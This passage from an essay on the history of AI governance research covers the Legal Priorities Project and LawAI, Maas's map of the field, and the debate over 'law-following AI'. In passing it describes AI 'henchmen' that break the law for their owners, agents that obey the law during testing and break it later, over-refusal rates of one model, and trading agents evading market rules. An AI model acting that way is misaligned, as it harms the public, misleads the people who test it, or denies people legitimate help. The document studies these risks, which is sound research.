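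Bad feeling on both sides made this harder. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined the field in 2022, he found that the two communities "despise each other". Relations have since improved in places. Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes research that treats AI systems as parts of larger social systems.

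The early field also had some grounding in STS, which both Dafoe and Miles Brundage had studied. In 2020 Brundage led a long report, with dozens of co-authors, on how AI developers could support their safety claims with evidence that others can check. It recommended outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety problems, and sharing information about accidents. The report addressed the kinds of institutional questions that STS scholars wanted the field to ask, but most of its recommendations were for AI developers and research funders, and few gave a role to the people the systems would affect.

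## How lawyers and political scientists entered the field

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked political scientists for help but left law off his lists of useful disciplines. Lawyers joined the field within a few years anyway. Some arrived through effective altruism, and others had been writing about AI since before the Future of Humanity Institute was founded.

### From a Harvard student group to the Institute for Law & AI

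In autumn 2018, members of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School had the idea for a project to identify which legal problems most deserved research. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez, with help from O'Keefe, turned it into an organisation called the Legal Priorities Project. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided its early funding, and it launched publicly in late 2020. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the organisation's current account of itself, dates its origins to 2019 and does not mention effective altruism or longtermism.

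The founders described their subject as a branch of global priorities research, the study of how to do the most good with limited resources. They placed that field between philosophy and economics. In their research agenda of early 2021, they explained how to choose among projects and proposed work on AI, synthetic biology and the design of institutions. The lawyers had largely accepted the philosophers' ranking of problems and were looking for legal tools to deal with those problems. Much of their early research was about whether the law should protect future generations, and it included surveys of law professors and of the public in several countries.

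Law students responded in large numbers. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project held a one-week summer institute in Oxford, for which 473 people applied and 35 were chosen. Of the applicants, 402 (85 per cent) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. Only 14 of them (about 3.5 per cent) were chosen, compared with 21 of the other 71 applicants (about 30 per cent). People who already knew the ideas may have written stronger applications, but the institute was meant to reach people with less exposure.

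The same preference affected senior hiring. In early 2022 the Legal Priorities Project advertised four positions for senior researchers and received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors. It made one offer, to Matthijs Maas, who had attended its summer fellowship the year before. In its report on 2022, the project named the shortage of senior legal researchers "already familiar with longtermism and/or existential risk" as its main bottleneck. According to Sandberg, FHI had struggled to appoint senior lawyers because of its faculty's rules. The Legal Priorities Project had no such rules, but it wanted lawyers who already shared its priorities.

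In 2023 the project decided to focus on AI. Its researchers expected transformative AI sooner than before, and ChatGPT had made legal academics and officials take the subject seriously. The collapse of FTX had also made both groups less receptive to longtermism. The project planned to study American law more closely, because an American company seemed most likely to build such systems. It also planned to write more reports for decision-makers. It had found conversations with policymakers useful and was unsure whether it should have started them earlier. It later renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI.

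In 2022 LawAI had the equivalent of about six full-time staff and spent about $1.1 million. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $5.1 million in 2025 and ended the year with 28 staff. Applications for its research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025. One team works on American law, another on EU law, and a third on legal ideas for more advanced AI.

Some of this work is the kind the early researchers neglected. During the 2025 dispute over a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, LawAI's lawyers pointed out that the freeze had problems under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike provisions of a budget bill that have too little to do with the budget. They briefed congressional staff on this and on what the freeze would mean for broadband grants. They also drafted model legislation for state and federal legislators and commented on the draft of the California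 expert report that shaped SB 53. In Europe, Winter advised the European Commission's AI Office on its code of practice for AI developers. Two of LawAI's former researchers joined that office in 2025.

### Maas's map of the field

Maas's main contribution to the field as a whole was to organise it. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) sorts the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that makes proposals.

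The first part covers what advanced AI could do, who is likely to build it, and the conditions under which governments might act. It also collects lessons from history, theory and formal models, including models of races between developers. The second part is the most useful for someone with a legal or political question. It lists the *actors* whose decisions matter, the *levers* each could use to affect AI development, and the *pathways* by which other people could persuade those actors to use their levers. The third part collects proposals, which Maas calls *products* once they are specific enough to put before a decision-maker.

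In licensing, for example, Congress is an actor, and a licensing law is one of its levers. Advocacy during the legislative process is a pathway, and a draft bill is a product. For courts, the levers include rulings that apply old doctrines to AI, and the pathways include legal scholarship and seminars for judges. Unlike Dafoe's agenda, Maas's map lists courts, legislatures and agencies separately, with several levers for each.

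Maas estimates that the map captures at best about 70 per cent of the relevant work, since much of it was unpublished, and he does not rank the proposals. He also found that researchers had done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals. Green-Lowe complained of much the same thing about two years later.

A list this broad can also mislead. Maas gives Intel 62 per cent of the graphics processor market and Nvidia 20 per cent. Those figures make sense only if they include the simple graphics units built into ordinary computers. An official deciding which company to regulate would need to know that Nvidia dominated the market for the chips that train AI.

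### A duty for AI agents to obey the law

Maas's map listed "law-following AI" as one pathway among dozens. O'Keefe had introduced the idea in online posts in 2022, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed it into *Law-Following AI*, a 73-page article for the *Fordham Law Review*. The article is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It deals mainly with future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

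An AI agent that does whatever its owner wants will commit fraud for a criminal and may break the law for an official. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". They want agents in high-stakes positions to be loyal only within the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. These laws would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

Normally only a person or an organisation can break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose a new category, the *legal actor*, for anything that the law treats as capable of acting and that has legal duties. A legal actor need not have rights. The law already separates rights from duties, since a small child has rights but few duties. To the objection that AI is only a tool, they reply that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it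 for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

They are most confident about AI agents that work for governments. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders out of conscience or because they fear prison or disgrace, and an AI agent may have none of these motives. Lawsuits and prosecutions are also weak checks on government, because officials often have immunity, the public pays most of the damages, and a president can pardon federal crimes.

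The human duties behind this could fall on whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. For example, a law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make anyone who deploys an agent that does not do so strictly liable. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several ways to enforce such duties:

- Before deployment, an agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. They favour this most strongly for sensitive government work and are unsure how far to extend it to private companies.
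- After a violation, victims could sue. Congress could create a right to sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen, and remove the immunities that block similar claims against human officials.
- Courts could cancel the effects of unlawful conduct, for instance by letting a person out of a contract that an AI henchman had tricked them into signing.
- Government agents could refuse to deal with other AI agents that lack proof of being law-following, and chips could refuse to run them.

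Developers had already taken steps in this direction. In early 2025, OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's asked its model to prefer answers less associated with illegal activity. A draft of the EU's code of practice listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that might create serious risks.

### Objections to law-following AI

A commenter on O'Keefe's original posts, which began with *Law-Following AI 1*, saw no need for law-following AI, arguing that an AI that does what people want will obey a law anyway if obeying it is clearly good. O'Keefe answered that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. A better reason, given in the 2025 article, is that the person giving the AI orders may want something illegal.

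In August 2025 LawAI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to encourage further research on the idea, and much of the discussion was about its weaknesses. Many of the criticisms appear in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Some participants thought liability would be enough for private companies. Employers are already liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, and courts could treat AI agents in a similar way. Others pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies much more secure. Few participants disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials, so the case for law-following AI held up better for government use than for private use.

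Other objections concern how strictly an agent should obey the law. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Zurich, for example, scrapped a traffic camera that had issued millions in fines. Legislatures also write many rules expecting officials to use discretion. An agent that never broke a minor rule might be useless in an emergency, but letting it decide which rules matter would give it a power that no legislature had granted.

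An agent must also decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignored the chance of bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. But some rules that bind the executive branch almost never reach a court. If every agent in government followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how all of them behaved overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country hear such disputes first. They leave open whether Congress could make agents in the executive branch refuse to follow the president's interpretation of a law.

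Doubts about whether AI can reason about law are losing force. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. It is harder to know whether an agent that can follow the law will do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent in Spanish law for giving duties to something that is not a legal person, but is more sceptical about the engineering, because an agent might obey the law during testing and break it later. A minimum score on such a test would then reveal little about how the agent behaved at work.

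Tests can also fail by making agents too cautious. O'Keefe and colleagues cite early 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which refused 85 to 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused, depending on the test, and answered only 71 to 85 per cent of those it should have answered. At those rates, an office with 1,000 requests, ten of them improper, would stop eight to ten of the improper ones and turn away between 149 and 287 proper ones. An actual office would do better, because such tests use unusually tricky requests and models have improved since. But an agency that had to work around its own software would have a strong reason to lower the test's pass mark.

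### Legal scholars who were there earlier

The article's footnotes cite many older works that owed nothing to effective altruism. Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI could be a legal person. In 2011 Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, published a book on the legal status of artificial agents. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in 2014 about who should pay when a driverless car causes a crash that nobody can explain. In 2017 Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve some algorithms before companies could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

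In a 2016 law review article, Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, outlined a statute under which Congress would create an agency to certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable for any harm. Certification would therefore be optional, and the courts would do much of the enforcement. Such an agency might struggle to find enough staff, but the plan included an authority, a penalty and a role for judges two years before Dafoe's agenda.

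Legal research on AI regulation already existed when the governance field took shape. The two developed mostly apart at first but have since grown closer. The *Proceedings* of the Cambridge workshop have 32 authors, and LawAI's annual report lists at least 12 of them as staff, fellows or affiliates. Most of the others work elsewhere, including Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance scholar, and Neel Guha, the lead author of the Stanford study of licensing and auditing. The governance field's founding network still has ties to legal research. *Law-Following AI* thanks Carl Shulman, one of the three people behind the 2013 race model, in its acknowledgements.

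By 2026 the wider subject had a name, legal alignment, which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls an emerging field of research.

### The routes from political science

Political scientists had been in the founding network since Dafoe joined in 2017, so what changed later was mainly how many there were and what they studied. Robert Trager, whom Dafoe thanked in the 2018 agenda, was then at the University of California, Los Angeles. He later led GovAI's work on international governance and now directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which brings together political scientists and computer scientists at Oxford University. The initiative gave Oxford a centre for AI governance outside the philosophy faculty. Trager also sits on LawAI's board, so the legal and political science groups now overlap. Ding moved the other way, from GovAI to a university post in political science.

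The *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, whose chapters began to appear online in 2022, brought together people from the founding network and from university departments. Its seven editors include Zhang, a political scientist formerly of GovAI, and Dafoe wrote one of the opening chapters. The lead editor, Justin Bullock, and two others came from public administration, the study of how government agencies work. Nobody in the table of fifteen early figures had that background, although two had degrees in public policy. The remaining editors were another political scientist, an economist and a philosopher. The book has sections on regulation, domestic policy and international politics, as well as on values.

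Other political scientists started from their own discipline. Michael Horowitz, who studies how armies adopt new weapons, published an article in 2018 on how AI might affect the balance of power, and later ran a Pentagon office for emerging technologies. Tallberg and his co-authors came to AI from the study of international organisations. In 2021 the journal *Policy and Society* published a special issue on governing AI, edited by Araz Taeihagh in Singapore. *Review of Policy Research* published one on the politics of AI in 2023, edited by Ulnicane and Tero Erkkilä.

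In that second issue, Daniel Schiff studied how AI reached the American policy agenda, a question the early researchers had hardly examined. He analysed 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, using a standard political science theory that an issue gets serious attention when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. The documents often mentioned ethics but focused more on economic and geopolitical problems, and their general statements about ethics seldom led to specific policies. They also called for public participation while leaving most of the work to experts.

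In a separate experiment, Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,000 state legislators on behalf of a think tank. Some emails emphasised expert information and others told a story. The stories drew at least as much engagement as the expert information. Clicking on an email is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, but the result is useful to anyone trying to interest legislators in a technical bill. It also suggests that a field made up mostly of researchers may overestimate how much support expertise alone can win for a proposal.

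### A proposal from 2019 and one from 2025

O'Keefe was the lead author of both the Windfall Clause and *Law-Following AI* and had legal training when writing each, so comparing the two can show what changed besides people's degrees.

| | Windfall Clause (2019 paper and 2020 report) | *Law-Following AI* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Existing contract and company law | Mostly new statutes and regulations |
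| Whose agreement it needs | One company's | That of Congress and usually the president |
| Enforcement | The organisation that is owed the money sues | Tests before deployment, lawsuits afterwards, and courts that cancel unlawful acts |
| Named institutions | Delaware's courts, but no particular recipient for the money | Congress, the federal courts and the Justice Department, but no agency to run the tests |
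| Main gaps | Wording for a company's charter; what a court would order after a breach | Which laws apply; how to test for compliance; what score is a pass |

The later proposal deals with public institutions that the earlier one was designed to avoid. It covers immunity, pardons, judicial panels, the president's power to interpret the law, and what happens if one means of enforcement fails. This is an improvement, and the years O'Keefe and his co-authors had spent among other lawyers probably helped.

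In other ways *Law-Following AI* is no closer to becoming law. It ends with ten open questions, including how to define an AI agent and which laws it should obey. In Green-Lowe's ranking, the article belongs at level 3 or 4, the levels furthest from a binding rule. It has more than 440 footnotes, too many for a congressional assistant with half an hour a year for AI to read. Scherer's 2016 plan was more specific about who would do what. O'Keefe and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to start a line of research, and that it would be premature to draft a bill before anyone can test whether an agent obeys the law.

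O'Keefe's work has since focused more on a particular institution. In May 2026 LawAI published his commentary *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, whose title uses the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in approving treaties and senior appointments.

### What the newcomers took for granted

Researchers from other disciplines can bring new assumptions. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have AI agents follow the law than a company's own list of values because, in a republic, elected representatives make the law and independent courts interpret it. Most of their examples are American. In a country that bans criticism of its ruler, a law-following agent would refuse to help the critics. They recognise that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, but they leave open how much to allow an AI agent.

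Some of the newer research still relied on simple models, as earlier work had. Henry Thompson, an economist and 2025 LawAI fellow, used one to argue that AI agents with alien goals might still behave normally if they faced limited budgets and government penalties. According to LawAI, the results suggest that legal institutions can partly replace technical methods for giving AI the right goals. Like the 2013 race model, Thompson's model isolates an incentive clearly, but it depends on a government able to detect and punish violations, a capacity that Guha and colleagues had found to be scarce.

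Recruitment may have preserved other assumptions. The Legal Priorities Project mostly chose people who already knew longtermist ideas. Green-Lowe suspected a similar pattern among grantmakers, with those from research backgrounds favouring research. The Project's 2023 plan to focus on American law rested on a forecast that advanced AI would arrive soon and in the United States. That forecast now looks well judged, but lawyers hired on that basis were less likely to ask what would be needed if AI spread more slowly, or what courts in Kenya or India should do.

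The assumption that laws written for people will work for machines is perhaps the hardest to check. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules written for human traders. Many crimes also require intent, which is difficult to establish for an AI system. An agent could then do serious damage without breaking any existing law, and legislators would have to write new rules.
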